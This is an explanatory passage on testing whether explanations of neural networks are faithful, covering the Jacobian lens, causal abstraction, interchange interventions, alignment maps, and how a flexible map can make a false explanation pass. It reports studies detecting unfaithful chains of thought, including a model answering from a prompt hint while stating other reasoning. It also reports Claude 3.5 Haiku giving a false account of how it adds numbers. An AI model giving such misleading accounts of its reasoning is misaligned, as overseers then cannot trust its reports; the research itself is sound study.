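Even if Ramsey and colleagues are right, such a log would still be possible. An observer could attribute a belief to a system based on everything it is disposed to do, without finding a separate place where the system stores that belief. But a log made this way could correctly list Clouseau's beliefs about the hotel and the train without showing which of them led him to suspect the butler.

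### What a model is disposed to say

Researchers can also start from the words and ask which parts of an activation push the model towards saying them. Gurnee and colleagues did this in 2026 with a method called the Jacobian lens. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, describe how it works. For a given layer, the method measures how a tiny change in the activation at one position in a text would change the model's final layer, both there and at all later positions. It averages these effects over a large collection of ordinary texts to get a table of numbers, J:

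J = average of Σ ∂(final activation at t′) / ∂(activation at t), for all t′ from t onwards

Multiplying an activation by J gives an estimate of its effect on the final layer, and the model's usual output step converts this into a score for each token. Each token therefore has its own direction in the layer. If the direction for "Paris" were (2, −1) and the activation were (3, 1), the score before the model's usual rescaling would be (2 × 3) + (−1 × 1) = 5. Together these directions make up what the researchers call J-space. Dutta and colleagues had translated the output of attention heads directly into words, whereas the lens also accounts for what later layers usually do with an activation.

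Although J-space accounts for only 6 to 7 per cent of an activation's variance, it was highly influential in Gurnee and colleagues' exchange experiment. This suggests that words can describe a disproportionately important part of an activation. But the experiment measured importance by the effect on the model's likely output, and the lens selects directions by the same standard, so the comparison favours J-space. The rest of the activation could matter for other things, such as keeping track of grammar or carrying out a calculation.

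The lens is also limited as a source of explanations because each direction corresponds to a single token, so a concept that takes several tokens to express, or has no name, has no direction of its own. Because J is an average over many texts, it can misrepresent what an activation does in a particular text. The output is a list of words with scores, so like a list of features, it can include "red" and "bridge" without showing whether the bridge is red.

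Wang and colleagues used the lens to look for unfaithful chains of thought. They compared faithful and unfaithful chains for the same question, and found the tokens whose directions best matched the difference at each layer and stage of the reasoning. The tokens associated with faithful chains related more to the details of the question and, later on, to checking, while those associated with unfaithful chains related mostly to explaining and reporting.

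The researchers then trained a simple classifier to recognise unfaithful chains from these patterns. Its balanced accuracy, averaged over five sets of questions, was 0.749 on Qwen3 and 0.737 on Llama 3.1, where guessing would score 0.5. The best alternative methods scored 0.655 and 0.644. On one set of questions, though, a classifier that used Qwen3's activations without translating them into words scored 0.819, close to the 0.852 of the method that translated them.

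These scores show that the directions contain information about faithfulness, but not that their verbal labels are accurate. The classifier uses only numbers that measure how closely an activation matches each direction. Swapping the labels of two directions would therefore leave its predictions unchanged but give a reader a different account of what the model was doing.

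## What a faithful explanation would have to match

Swapping two labels in an explanation would make it false without changing the network, so a test of faithfulness has to compare the words with what the network does. Barez and colleagues use causal abstraction for this comparison. Under this standard, an explanation has to give the right results for changes to the network's internal states, but it can omit any detail that doesn't affect those results.

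### Two ways to reach the same result

A causal model consists of variables, their possible values, and a rule for computing each variable's value from the values of others. Running the model means setting the inputs and applying the rules in order. Intervening on it means replacing a variable's rule with a fixed value and leaving the other rules unchanged. A neural network is already a causal model, since its units are variables and its weights supply the rules. An explanation in words becomes a causal model once someone lists the variables it mentions and writes down how each depends on the others.

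Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use causal models to define when a system carries out a particular computation. Call the network L, for low-level, and the simpler model H, for high-level. Their condition is:

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here i is an intervention on the network, such as setting two hidden units to zero, and L_i is the network after that intervention. Run(L_i) is the list of all its units' values when the calculation ends. The alignment map τ (tau) translates this list into values of the simple model's variables. The function ω (omega) translates the intervention, so "set these two units to zero" might become "set the second comparison to 'equal'". H_ω(i) is the simple model after the translated intervention.

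One can therefore intervene on the network, run it, and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the simple model. If both routes give the same result for every intervention that ω translates, the simple model is a causal abstraction of the network. Doing nothing counts as an intervention, so the two routes must also agree when the network runs undisturbed.

### A network that compares pairs

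The researchers' example comes from psychology. An experimenter shows a child or an animal two pairs of objects, and the right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The simplest version has four inputs, each 0 or 1. Suppose someone explains a network that does this task by saying, "It checks whether the first two inputs are equal, whether the last two are, and whether those answers agree." As a causal model, this explanation has four input variables, a variable for each of the two comparisons and one for the final answer.

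The network has four input units, two hidden layers of four units each and one output unit. If the inputs are a, b, c and d, the first hidden layer contains these values:

max(0, a − b), max(0, b − a), max(0, c − d), max(0, d − c)

Let p be the size of the difference between a and b, and q the size of the difference between c and d. The second hidden layer contains max(0, p − q), max(0, q − p), p and q. The output unit combines them with weights of 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99:

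output = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q)

An output of 0 means "yes" and anything higher means "no". If both pairs match, p and q are 0, and so is the output. If neither pair matches, p and q are 1 and the sum is −1.98, which the output unit replaces with 0. If only one pair matches, the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01.

The alignment map assigns the first two units of the first hidden layer to the first comparison and the other two to the second comparison. A comparison counts as "equal" if its two units have the same value. The second hidden layer doesn't correspond to anything in the explanation.

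An interchange intervention can test whether the network gets its answers in the way the explanation describes, which correct answers alone don't show. It replaces an internal state with the corresponding state from another input. On the input 0001, the first hidden layer contains 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the output is 0.01, which means "no". On 1111, the layer contains only zeros. If the explanation is right, copying the third and fourth units from the run on 1111 into the run on 0001 should make the network treat the last two inputs as equal. Both comparisons would then give "equal", and because they agree, the answer would be "yes". The output does change to 0, which means "yes".

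With 16 possible inputs, there are 16 × 16 = 256 interventions of this kind on the third and fourth units, and the explanation gives the right result for all of them. It can fail on other numbers, because the alignment map covers only zeros and ones. On the inputs 0, 1, 0 and 300, neither pair matches, but the output is 1.01, which means "no". The explanation holds only within a certain range of inputs, and a careful writer would mention that range.

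### A rival explanation with the same answers

Now consider a different explanation: "It compares the first input with the third and the second with the fourth, and checks whether those answers agree." For zeros and ones, this gives the same answer as the original explanation every time. On 0001, for example, the first and third inputs match but the second and fourth don't, so the answer is "no". Nobody could tell the two explanations apart by looking at the network's answers. (With more kinds of object they could. For the objects A, A, B and C, the original explanation gives "no" and the rival gives "yes".)

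The first hidden layer contains only zeros on both 0000 and 0011. But the first and third inputs match on 0000 and differ on 0011, so a network that compared them would have to be in a different state in each case. Everything after the first hidden layer depends only on that layer, so the later states are also the same in both cases. The hidden layers therefore lack the information needed for the rival explanation's first comparison, and no alignment map, however complicated, could find it there.

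An intervention also counts against the rival explanation, which claims that some state carries the comparison between the first and third inputs. If one did, copying only that state from the run on 0011 into the run on 0000 should change the answer from "yes" to "no". But the hidden units are identical in the two runs, so copying any of them across leaves the answer at "yes".

The rival is therefore false, even though it predicts every answer correctly. Causal abstraction can distinguish a model that copies a network's answers from a description of how the network reaches them. Rudin relied on the same distinction when she criticized ProPublica's model of COMPAS.

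### Which details an explanation can drop

An explanation can sound natural and predict every output but still be unfaithful. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, a and b. Its three hidden units contain max(0, a − b), max(0, b − a) and a + b, and the output is half their sum. For 5 and 3, the units contain 2, 0 and 8, so the output is 5. The paper simplifies this network to a model that checks which number is larger and then outputs that number.

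An interchange intervention shows that the simple model is too simple. On the inputs 1 and 2, the first two hidden units contain 0 and 1, which under the simple model means "the second number is larger". Copying these values into the run on 5 and 3 should make the network output the second number, 3, but it outputs (0 + 1 + 8) ÷ 2 = 4.5. Geiger and colleagues call the simple model an abstraction of the network, but it doesn't meet their own condition for one. A better explanation is that the network takes the average of the two numbers and adds half the difference between them. This gives the correct output of 4.5, because the average of 5 and 3 is 4 and half of the copied difference is 0.5.

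The same paper proves that an alignment map of this kind simplifies a network using only three operations: dropping variables, grouping several variables into one, and treating different values of a variable as the same. The explanation of the equality network uses all three by dropping the second hidden layer, grouping hidden units in pairs, and counting both "0 then 1" and "1 then 0" as "different". Treating those two cases as the same is harmless because the network's later steps also treat them alike. In the network that finds the larger number, later steps use the size of the difference, but the simple model keeps only its direction.

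Leaving out detail can make an explanation better. The philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a crimson target, "It pecked because the target was crimson" wrongly suggests that it would have ignored a scarlet one. "Because the target was red" is less specific but gives a better idea of how the bird would respond to other targets. So although words are coarser than activations, this counts against a verbal explanation only if the network uses the distinctions that the words ignore.

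### Looking for a variable in a direction

Geiger, Harding and Icard designed the equality network by hand and gave each comparison its own units. Trained networks usually have distributed representations, so copying whole units in them can make a true explanation look false.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that decides whether two inputs, a and b, are both 1. Its hidden units contain the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

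h₁ = 0.94a − 0.34b

h₂ = 0.34a + 0.94b

The network outputs "yes" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. The sum is 1.88 for two ones and at most 1.28 for any other input.

Suppose someone claims that h₁ represents a, h₂ represents b, and the network then checks whether both are 1. When a is 0 and b is 1, h₁ is −0.34 and h₂ is 0.94. If the claim were right, replacing h₁ with 0.60, its value when both inputs are 1, would make the network answer "yes". But h₁ and h₂ then add up to only 1.54, so the network still answers "no".

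The alignment map is at fault here, and the explanation is fine. The two hidden values are the coordinates of a point on a plane, where a lies along a direction 20 degrees from the h₁ axis. If we copy only the point's position along this direction and leave its perpendicular position unchanged, the hidden values become 0.60 and 1.28. Their total is 1.88, and the network answers "yes", as the explanation requires.

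Distributed alignment search looks for such directions automatically. Researchers choose a causal model, a layer of the network and how many dimensions each variable may occupy. A program then rotates the layer's axes, copies positions along the new axes from one run to another, and compares the network's outputs with those of the causal model. It adjusts the rotation to make the outputs agree as often as possible, much as training adjusts weights, but the network's own weights stay fixed.

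Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these interventions whose result the causal model predicts correctly. The interventions that mix two different inputs make it a test of the explanation. If each run received only its own states, nothing would change, and the score would measure only how well the causal model predicts the network's ordinary answers.

Geiger and colleagues tested the method on networks they had trained to compare pairs of objects. The causal model with two separate comparisons matched directions in the first hidden layer with an accuracy of up to 1.00, where guessing would score about 0.50. Searching through groups of whole units reached 0.60, and the unit-by-unit alignment closest to the learned one reached 0.73. The scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers measured them on the same examples they used to find the rotation and reported the best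 of three attempts. But the gap between directions and units is large, and both methods were tested on the same networks.

The researchers also tested two other causal models that give the right answer to every question. One first identifies the first object and does everything else in the final step. It scored about 0.5, so the network doesn't seem to work that way. The other first compares the first two objects and does everything else in the final step. It scored up to 0.99, which isn't surprising, because a network that makes both comparisons also makes the first. This explanation is true as well, but less detailed than the one with both comparisons.

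A second experiment shows that a perfect score can still leave an important question open. The researchers trained BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a car" follows from the same sentence with "taxi", because a taxi is a car. If the sentences contain "not", the relation reverses. A causal model with one variable for the relation between the two words and another for the presence of "not" achieved an accuracy of 1.00.

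BERT seemed to store the two words separately rather than work out the relation between them and store that. When the researchers searched within the part of the activation that seemed to hold the relation, they could split it into one part for each word, with an accuracy of up to 0.98. The original test could not distinguish these possibilities, because copying both words from another run also copies the relation between them. In the networks that compared objects, a similar search found no separate record of the first object, so those networks had apparently stored the relation itself.

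The researchers also applied the search to untrained networks with random weights. It could not raise the score above chance in small networks, but it could in networks with very large hidden layers. A high score is therefore weaker evidence for an explanation when the search has more to choose from. Some researchers have proved that almost any explanation can be made to fit if there are no limits on the alignment map.

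In 2023, Wu and colleagues applied this approach to Alpaca, a much larger language model, which they asked, among other things, whether a price lay between two amounts. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite this as one of many studies that look for causal variables in directions in language models. They also cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, reporting that finding such variables helps predict how a model will do on variants of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira. Successful predictions about such variants are better evidence for an explanation than a high score on the examples used to find the variables.

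### From a sentence to a causal model

All these tests apply to causal models, so someone first has to translate the sentence into one. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) show how to do this in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, using a network that adds three numbers. They start from the idea that the network might add the first two numbers and then add the third, as a person would. They turn this into a causal model with one variable for the sum of the first two numbers and another for the third, and then look for places in the network that could hold those variables.

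If a network adds three numbers and a particular place in it holds the sum of the first two, copying that place's contents from a run on 4, 5 and 6 into a run on 1, 2 and 3 should change the output from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. But the output would also be 12 if that place held the sum of the last two numbers, because 1 + 5 + 6 = 12. Copying from a run on 4, 6 and 9 instead would distinguish the two cases, because the outputs would be 13 and 16 respectively. Geiger and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring a match for every pair of inputs, but an experimenter who tried only a few pairs might not be able to tell the two cases apart.

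"It adds the three numbers" is less specific. On the most natural reading, it doesn't specify an order, so it is true of a network that adds them in either order or all at once. A causal model for each of these three cases could pass or fail the test separately.

Other sentences are true on one reading and false on another. "The equality network answers 'yes' if the number of ones is even" correctly describes the network's answers to all 16 inputs. It can be read as a causal model with only the inputs, the answer and the rule connecting them, and that model is a correct causal abstraction, although it leaves out what happens in between. But many people would take the sentence to mean that the network counts the ones and then checks whether the total is even. That is false, because the hidden layers are in the same state for 0000 and 0011, which contain different numbers of ones.

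The word "and" can leave unclear whether one step uses the result of another. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a second causal model for the same task. One of its variables compares the first two inputs, while another works out the final answer directly from all four. The model outputs that answer without using the comparison. The explanation "It checks whether the first two inputs are equal, and it works out whether the pairs are alike" is true of both models. But changing the comparison by hand would change the answer only in the original model. A writer could remove the ambiguity by adding "and uses the result".

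Verbs such as "checks" and "knows" imply that an internal state represents something. Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt three criteria for representation. The state has to carry information about the thing it represents, the system has to use that information, and the state has to be capable of being wrong. The third and fourth hidden units of the equality network meet all three. They carry information about whether the last two inputs are equal, and the later layers use it. When someone copies zeros into these units during the run on 0001, the units misrepresent the last two inputs as equal, which causes the network to give the wrong answer. So it's reasonable to say that the network "checks" whether the last two inputs are equal, without suggesting that it understands equality or is aware of anything.

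People constantly deal with ambiguous sentences, usually by asking what the speaker meant or adding a few words, so the need for translation doesn't make verbal explanations hopelessly vague. But it does limit what an experiment can establish. If a causal model passes every test but its author summarises it loosely, readers may believe a different causal model that would have failed. The safest approach is to fix the reading before running the experiment and to write the explanation so that readers arrive at the same variables.

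Some researchers are trying to generate explanations automatically. *CAuSE* (2025) describes a system that uses a language model to explain classifiers, which sort images and text into categories but can't explain themselves. It applies principles from causal abstraction so that the explanations reflect the classifier's real reasoning. Automation could save a great deal of work, but readers would still have to know which variables the explanations refer to.

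### Four conditions for a chain of thought

Barez and colleagues divide faithfulness into four conditions, which they call jointly necessary:

1. Causal relevance: every step in the reasoning matters to the conclusion.
2. Causal dependence: the conclusion depends on the stated reasoning and not on something else.
3. Completeness: the reasoning discloses all the critical causes of the conclusion.
4. Soundness: the reasoning is correct by the appropriate standards, such as those of logic or law.

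They present these as parts of a single definition, based on causal abstraction, but the conditions don't all follow from it.

The steps of a faithful explanation must be causally relevant only if the text presents each one as contributing to the answer. A correct causal model can include a variable that nothing else uses, like the comparison in the second model of the equality task. A chain of thought normally presents its steps as how the answer was reached, so an unused step would make it false. But the negation test is stricter than causal abstraction requires, because it fails any step that has a backup, and a causal model can include the backup.

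Causal dependence follows more directly. According to the chain of thought in the perimeter example, the model added sides of 5, 12 and 13 centimetres. To test this, a researcher could replace the model's internal state for the long side with its state for the long side of a triangle with sides of 8, 15 and 17 centimetres. If the chain is right, the answer should change from 30 to 5 + 12 + 17 = 34. If the model instead copied its answer from a hint in the prompt, the answer would probably stay at 30, but changing the hint would change it. The causal model behind the chain would then be wrong about both interventions. A researcher who never varied the hint or the internal state might not notice, so the interventions have to include the suspected cause.

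Causal abstraction only partly ensures that an explanation is complete. The explanation can't ignore an input that affects the answer, because it would then make wrong predictions when that input changed. But it can leave out any number of intermediate steps. The sentence about an even number of ones, read as a description of the answers alone, satisfies the condition and leaves out every step. Whether an explanation is complete enough therefore depends on which steps the reader wants to understand, and causal abstraction doesn't determine that.

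A faithful explanation doesn't have to be sound, because if the model makes a mistake, the explanation should describe that mistake. When the equality network answers "no" to 0, 1, 0 and 300, a faithful explanation would be that a difference of 300 outweighs a difference of 1. That is a poor way to check whether two pairs are alike, but it is how the network does it. Barez and colleagues seem to agree when they write that soundness is "not a strict requirement" because a model can reason incorrectly, but this contradicts their statement that all four conditions are necessary. Soundness is better understood as something people want from a model's reasoning, whether or not the explanation is faithful.

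Causal abstraction also gives a precise sense in which Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it adds 36 and 59 is false and not just incomplete. A causal model based on that account would need a variable for the carried digit, but the alignment map apparently couldn't match that variable to anything in the network.

Barez and colleagues also describe a weaker standard than faithfulness. They call a chain of thought causal if each written step has a corresponding activation that measurably affects later steps and the answer, even if the text omits other important pathways. Causal abstraction would also require each of those activations to affect the answer in the way the text describes. In the network that finds the larger of two numbers, the first two hidden units affect the output, but "it outputs whichever number is larger" is the wrong account of how they do it.

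## When a match is too easy to find

Whether an explanation passes a causal-abstraction test depends on the alignment map between the network's internal states and the explanation's variables. A researcher who is free to choose any map can make a false explanation pass. Philosophers encountered much the same problem before anyone tested neural networks this way.

### A rock that runs a program

In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam discussed the idea that a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping pairs its states with the computation's states, so that changes in one mirror changes in the other. Geiger and colleagues write in their paper on computational explanation that Putnam and John Searle later argued that this condition is so weak that it is trivial.

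Suppose a rock warms in the sun from 10 degrees to 11, 12 and 13, while a program goes through the states on, off, on, off. If 10 and 12 degrees count as "on" and 11 and 13 as "off", the rock goes through the program's states in the right order. The same trick works for any other four-step program. Whoever wrote the mapping already knew what the program would do and copied it in.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the state of a computation usually has several components, like the cells of a memory. To carry out the computation, a system needs a separate part for each component, and the parts have to affect one another as the components do. For example, suppose a circuit has three switches, and the third turns on only if the first two are on. A rock would need three parts to implement it, and the third would have to respond correctly to all four settings of the other two, including settings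 that never came up. A list of the rock's temperatures provides neither the separate parts nor the required responses.

Causal abstraction makes Chalmers's requirement precise because it tests the parts by intervening on them, but this doesn't remove the problem either.

### Any network and any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under certain assumptions, a perfect alignment map exists between any neural network and any algorithm for the same task. The map is a reversible recoding of a layer's activation into a list of numbers of the same length, in which each variable of the algorithm has its own numbers. To test a variable, an experimenter recodes the activation, copies in that variable's numbers from another run, reverses the recoding and lets the network continue.

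The theorem assumes that:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts.
2. Every layer keeps distinct inputs distinct, so two different inputs never produce the same activation.
3. For every layer and every possible output, some activation of that layer leads to that output.
4. The network is big enough to give each variable its own unit, in an order that suits the algorithm, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
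5. The network gives the right answer for every input.

The proof relies on the fact that countably many inputs and interventions can't use up the real numbers. In each position of the new list, the map can therefore give every activation that occurs its own number. Any one of these numbers then identifies the whole activation, which identifies the input because the layers keep inputs distinct. With a large enough table, one could use that number to look up the value any variable should have.

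Copying a number from another run produces a mixed list that no ordinary run would give. The map's designer can choose which activation this list turns back into, so they pick an unused one that leads to the output the algorithm requires. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists, and because networks are continuous, there are infinitely many others near it. The network then passes every test, but only because the designer built the required outputs into the map.

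The hand-built network that compares two pairs of inputs violates the second assumption. Its 16 input combinations produce only nine different states in the first hidden layer and four in the second. This is why no map could make the rival explanation fit, that the network compares the first input with the third and the second with the fourth.

Adding a single unit can remove that protection. Suppose someone adds a spare unit to the first hidden layer that holds a number from 0 to 15 identifying the input, and the later layers ignore it. The network works as before, but a map can now use the spare unit to compute whether the first and third inputs match. If an experimenter copies this comparison from the run on 0011 into the run on 0000, the rival explanation predicts "no". The map can turn the mixed list into an activation whose original four units contain 0, 0, 0 and 1, which makes the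 network output "no". The rival explanation passes, even though the network never compares the first input with the third.

Real networks often keep such traces. Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer with random starting weights almost certainly keeps all its inputs distinct, if one ignores rounding. They also trained a network to compare pairs of objects and ran it on 1,280,000 random inputs without finding two identical activations. The traces can be very faint. In the third layer, the closest activations were about 0.0003 apart for inputs that agreed on both comparisons and 0.015 apart for inputs that did not.

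### High scores for untrained networks

The theorem shows that a map exists, but not that anyone could find it. The proof also assumes an unlimited supply of unused activations, which computers lack because they round numbers. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map: some selected whole units, some rotated the layer's axes, and some were reversible neural networks. They measured interchange intervention accuracy on examples they had not used to train the maps.

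When the map was a rotation, the explanation with two separate comparisons fitted the third layer of the pair-comparing networks much worse than the earlier layers. When the map was a reversible network, it fitted every layer almost perfectly. The most complex maps also scored over 80 per cent on networks with random weights, which had not learned the task.

The exception was the explanation that the network first identifies the first object, which scored about 50 per cent with every kind of map. Geiger and colleagues cite the difficulty of finding the required maps as a sign of how contrived they are, but most of the difficulty was with this explanation. When Sutter and colleagues used only 1,000 training examples, the map for even this explanation scored over 99 per cent on those examples, so it was probably too small for the full set.

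The researchers then tested language models from the Pythia family, with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. As in Munigety's study of GPT-2 small, the models had to name the person to whom someone gives something. The proposed explanation was that a model checks which of the two people is giving and then names the other. Only the two larger models learned the task, yet the reversible maps reached 100 per cent on models of every size before training, when their weights were random. The theorem does not cover these results, because it assumes that the network can do the task.

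A further experiment is more damaging, because the researchers knew which algorithm was right. The network saw three pairs of objects and had to answer "yes" if the first two pairs both matched or the last two pairs both matched. One method checks these two conditions separately and answers "yes" if either holds. Another checks whether the middle pair matches and whether at least one outer pair does, and answers "yes" if both hold. Sutter and colleagues trained a network to store the first method's two results in its second layer. When the map was a rotation, the first method scored perfectly in that layer and the second about 75 per cent, but the difference almost disappeared when the map was a reversible network.

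A layer that held only the first method's results could not have supported the second method. Those results are both "no" whether only the middle pair matches or only the first pair does, but the second method has to tell these cases apart. The successful map must therefore have used information that the first method does not need, much like the number in the spare unit.

### What this means for a text

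Testing a description against an activation requires a way to translate between words and numbers. If the translator is powerful enough, a false description can pass because the translator makes up for its errors. This is a practical concern for natural language autoencoders, because the language model that rebuilds activations from text is far more flexible than a rotation. A good control is to train the same kind of translator on a description known to be false. If it scores just as well, the original score is not evidence that the original description is true.

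Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's consequence more readily. They hold that a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it, because an experimenter can use the map to control the network as if it were running that algorithm. But they deny that every such algorithm is a good explanation of the network.

Their example is the equality task's second causal model, which compares the first two inputs but doesn't use the result. Someone who knows the final answer and the first comparison can deduce the second comparison. If the answer is "no" and the first pair matches, for instance, the second pair must differ. A map can therefore present this model as one that makes two comparisons and combines them. But under that map, "changing the first comparison" also means replacing the rule for the final answer.

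Geiger and colleagues can call this an implementation because they are defining a technical term, but their definition is a poor standard for an explanation in words. Someone who reads "it compares the two pairs and combines the results" will take this to describe what the model does when nobody is rewriting its rules, and that description is false.

### Allowing only linear maps

A linear map, such as a rotation, multiplies numbers by fixed weights and adds them up, so it can't contain a table of answers. The main reason for allowing only linear maps is that a unit in the next layer also begins by adding up weighted inputs. If a linear map can extract a piece of information, the next layer probably can too. Neuroscientists use the same rule of thumb for brains.

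The experiments support this restriction. Rotations could distinguish the method a network had learned from the one it had not, while more powerful maps couldn't. In the largest Pythia model, the linear map's score also rose roughly as the model got better at the task. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards linear maps, but they cannot formally justify the intuition.

The restriction to linear maps rules out any false explanation that only a non-linear map could match, but it also rules out some true ones. Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a vector whose direction gave the symbol and whose length gave its place in the sequence. A linear map can't separate two copies of the same symbol that lie along one line, so it would miss a correct account of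 this code. Geiger and colleagues know of no such case for a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. On present evidence, the restriction may rule out few true explanations of chatbots.

### A direction that the network never used

Linear maps can also make a false explanation appear correct. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues argued that intervening on a direction can create an illusion by changing the output through a parallel pathway instead of the feature the researchers meant to control.

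A network with three hidden units shows how this could happen. For an input x, the units contain x, 0 and x. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the network returns x. The first unit doesn't affect the output, and the second is always 0.

An intervention can target the diagonal between the first two units. On an input of 1 the units contain 1, 0 and 1, and on an input of 5 they contain 5, 0 and 5. Copying only the position along the diagonal from the second run into the first adds 2 to each of the first two units, which gives 3, 2 and 1. The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the diagonal had carried the input to the output, but in an ordinary run the third unit does that. The intervention worked by using information from the first unit, which doesn't affect the output, to change the second, which is normally 0.

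Wu and colleagues replied that such illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating an intervention and need not be a basic flaw in the method. According to Sutter and colleagues, they also argued that whether something counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality. (Atticus Geiger is an author of both the reply and the published version of the critique.)

The three-unit network suggests that both sides are partly right. The diagonal is a cause if a cause is anything that changes the output as predicted when someone sets it by hand. But it is the wrong thing to cite when explaining how the network produced its answer without interference, which is what a verbal explanation is nearly always meant to do. An experimenter could have noticed the problem here, since copying either of the first two units alone changes nothing and the second unit took a value that no input produces.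 The accuracy score includes neither check, so a high score with a linear map makes a false explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Charging for complexity

Researchers could allow non-linear maps but count a map's complexity against it. The maps in the theorem would then do badly, because they need an entry for every activation that might occur. The Pythia results give some reason to think that complexity is informative. Before training, the largest model needed a map of several layers for a near-perfect match, but after training one or two layers were enough.

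It is hard to decide how heavily to penalise complexity. If a true explanation scores 99 per cent with a four-layer map and a false one scores 93 per cent with a rotation, the size of the penalty determines which ranks higher. Researchers faced the same choice with the probes that detect information in activations. Some measured how well a probe could memorise arbitrary labels, and others measured how many bits it took to describe the probe, but Sutter and colleagues say the debate was never resolved. A complexity penalty can therefore rank explanations, but it can't show that the highest-ranked one is true.

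### New inputs and new behaviour

A map that encodes the answers for one set of inputs may fail on another. The main Pythia experiment tested the maps on new sentences containing names already used to fit the maps. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, even the complex maps failed on the untrained model. On the trained model, the reversible map still scored perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well. The earlier perfect match with the untrained model apparently depended on reusing the names.

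New examples are not always enough, though. In the experiment with three pairs of objects, the test inputs were new lists of random numbers, and the wrong method still passed. A harder test would use inputs of a different kind. Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or both differ. If she compares the items within each pair and then compares the results, she should also be able to handle a pair of arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. If she fails, she has not learned the general method, even if that method predicted all her earlier answers.

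The same reasoning applies to networks. Geiger and colleagues argue that if an explanation describes parts the network uses, a new input should affect those parts in the right way without anyone adjusting the map. A contrived map gives no reason to expect this. They also want explanations to predict how a system will behave after further training, which a map fitted to its present state could easily get wrong.

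This is probably the most useful of the replies, because a failed prediction counts directly against what the explanation claimed about the new cases, at least under the map being tested. Success is less decisive, because the theorem guarantees a perfect map for every input that meets its assumptions, including untried ones, so success on new inputs can't logically rule out a false explanation. But finding such a map without having seen those inputs would take a good deal of luck, especially if they were very different from the old ones.

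### How sure the score is

Even with a sensible map, a score based on a sample of interventions is uncertain. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides statistical guarantees for such scores, after the researcher states which inputs and interventions the claim covers. The choice of interventions matters because an explanation might hold when an experimenter swaps a tenth of its variables at a time but fail when half of them change together.

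If the number of tests n is fixed in advance, the true score lies within √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)) of the measured one with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 tests and 95 per cent confidence, that is about 4.3 percentage points either way. Getting within one point would take more than 18,000 tests.

That guarantee fails if researchers keep checking the score and stop when they like it. Asiaee also gives wider intervals that stay valid however often someone checks. With the simplest version, the margin after 1,000 tests is about 9.5 points. In the paper's experiments, a version that accounts for how much the results vary needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests. Researchers can also focus on interventions that seem likely to fail, as long as they weight the results to correct for that selection.

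These guarantees would prevent a researcher from mistaking a lucky sample for a faithful explanation. But the method takes the explanation and its alignment map as given. If the map contains the answers, the score will be misleading, and running more tests will make it more precise without correcting it.

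## Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Few explanations of a neural network pass every test. An explanation that correctly predicts the effects of 70 per cent of interventions might be mostly true of the network, or it might describe a process that never happens and be right by luck. If faithfulness is a yes-or-no matter, the explanation is unfaithful in either case.

Jacovi and Goldberg proposed in 2020 that researchers should ask how faithful an explanation is, rather than whether it is faithful. They had noticed that one group would propose a method of explanation, then another would find a counterexample and declare the method unfaithful. They thought no method was likely ever to be strictly faithful, so they wanted a standard for judging when one is faithful enough to be useful.

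Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) suggested comparing how faithful an explanation method is across models and tasks, since a method might work well when a model judges whether film reviews are positive but badly when it answers questions. They also suggested comparing faithfulness across inputs to the same model, so that people could trust explanations of some decisions even if others were unreliable. They left the exact measures for others to develop, and researchers have since measured several different things they call faithfulness.

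### Four things that can vary

One explanation of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers is that it estimates the size of the sum on one route and finds the last digit on another. This explanation might be true of two-digit numbers but not of longer ones. Even for two-digit numbers, it might correctly predict the results of most interventions but not all, and interchange intervention accuracy measures the proportion it gets right. It might be coarse, naming the two routes but none of the features on them. It might also leave out a third route that contributed to the answer.

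An explanation can do well in one of these respects and badly in another. "It outputs the sum" accurately covers every input that the model gets right, but it gives no detail. A list of the features on each route is detailed, but it can be wrong in many more places. "This explanation is 80 per cent faithful" therefore means very little until someone specifies what the percentage measures.

### Covering more inputs

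Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, measured the trade-off between accuracy and the share of inputs covered. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 until it made no mistakes, then tested several causal models on each of its 12 layers. Under some of these models, a layer still held the three numbers separately; under others, it held the sum of two of them; and under one, it held the complete sum.

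In the first four layers, the models that kept the numbers separate were highly accurate. By layer 11, only the model with the complete sum fitted. In the layers between, every model with a partial sum correctly predicted the effects of some interventions but not others, so the network seemed to move gradually from one stage to the next. Models that added the first two numbers first fitted better than those that started with any other pair. Pîslar and colleagues think this is because GPT-2 reads from left to right, so when it processes the second number, it can use the first but not the third.

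The model with the complete sum is called the trivial model because it describes the network's answers but none of the steps towards them. It scored 100 per cent in every layer, so anyone who wanted only a high score could always choose it.

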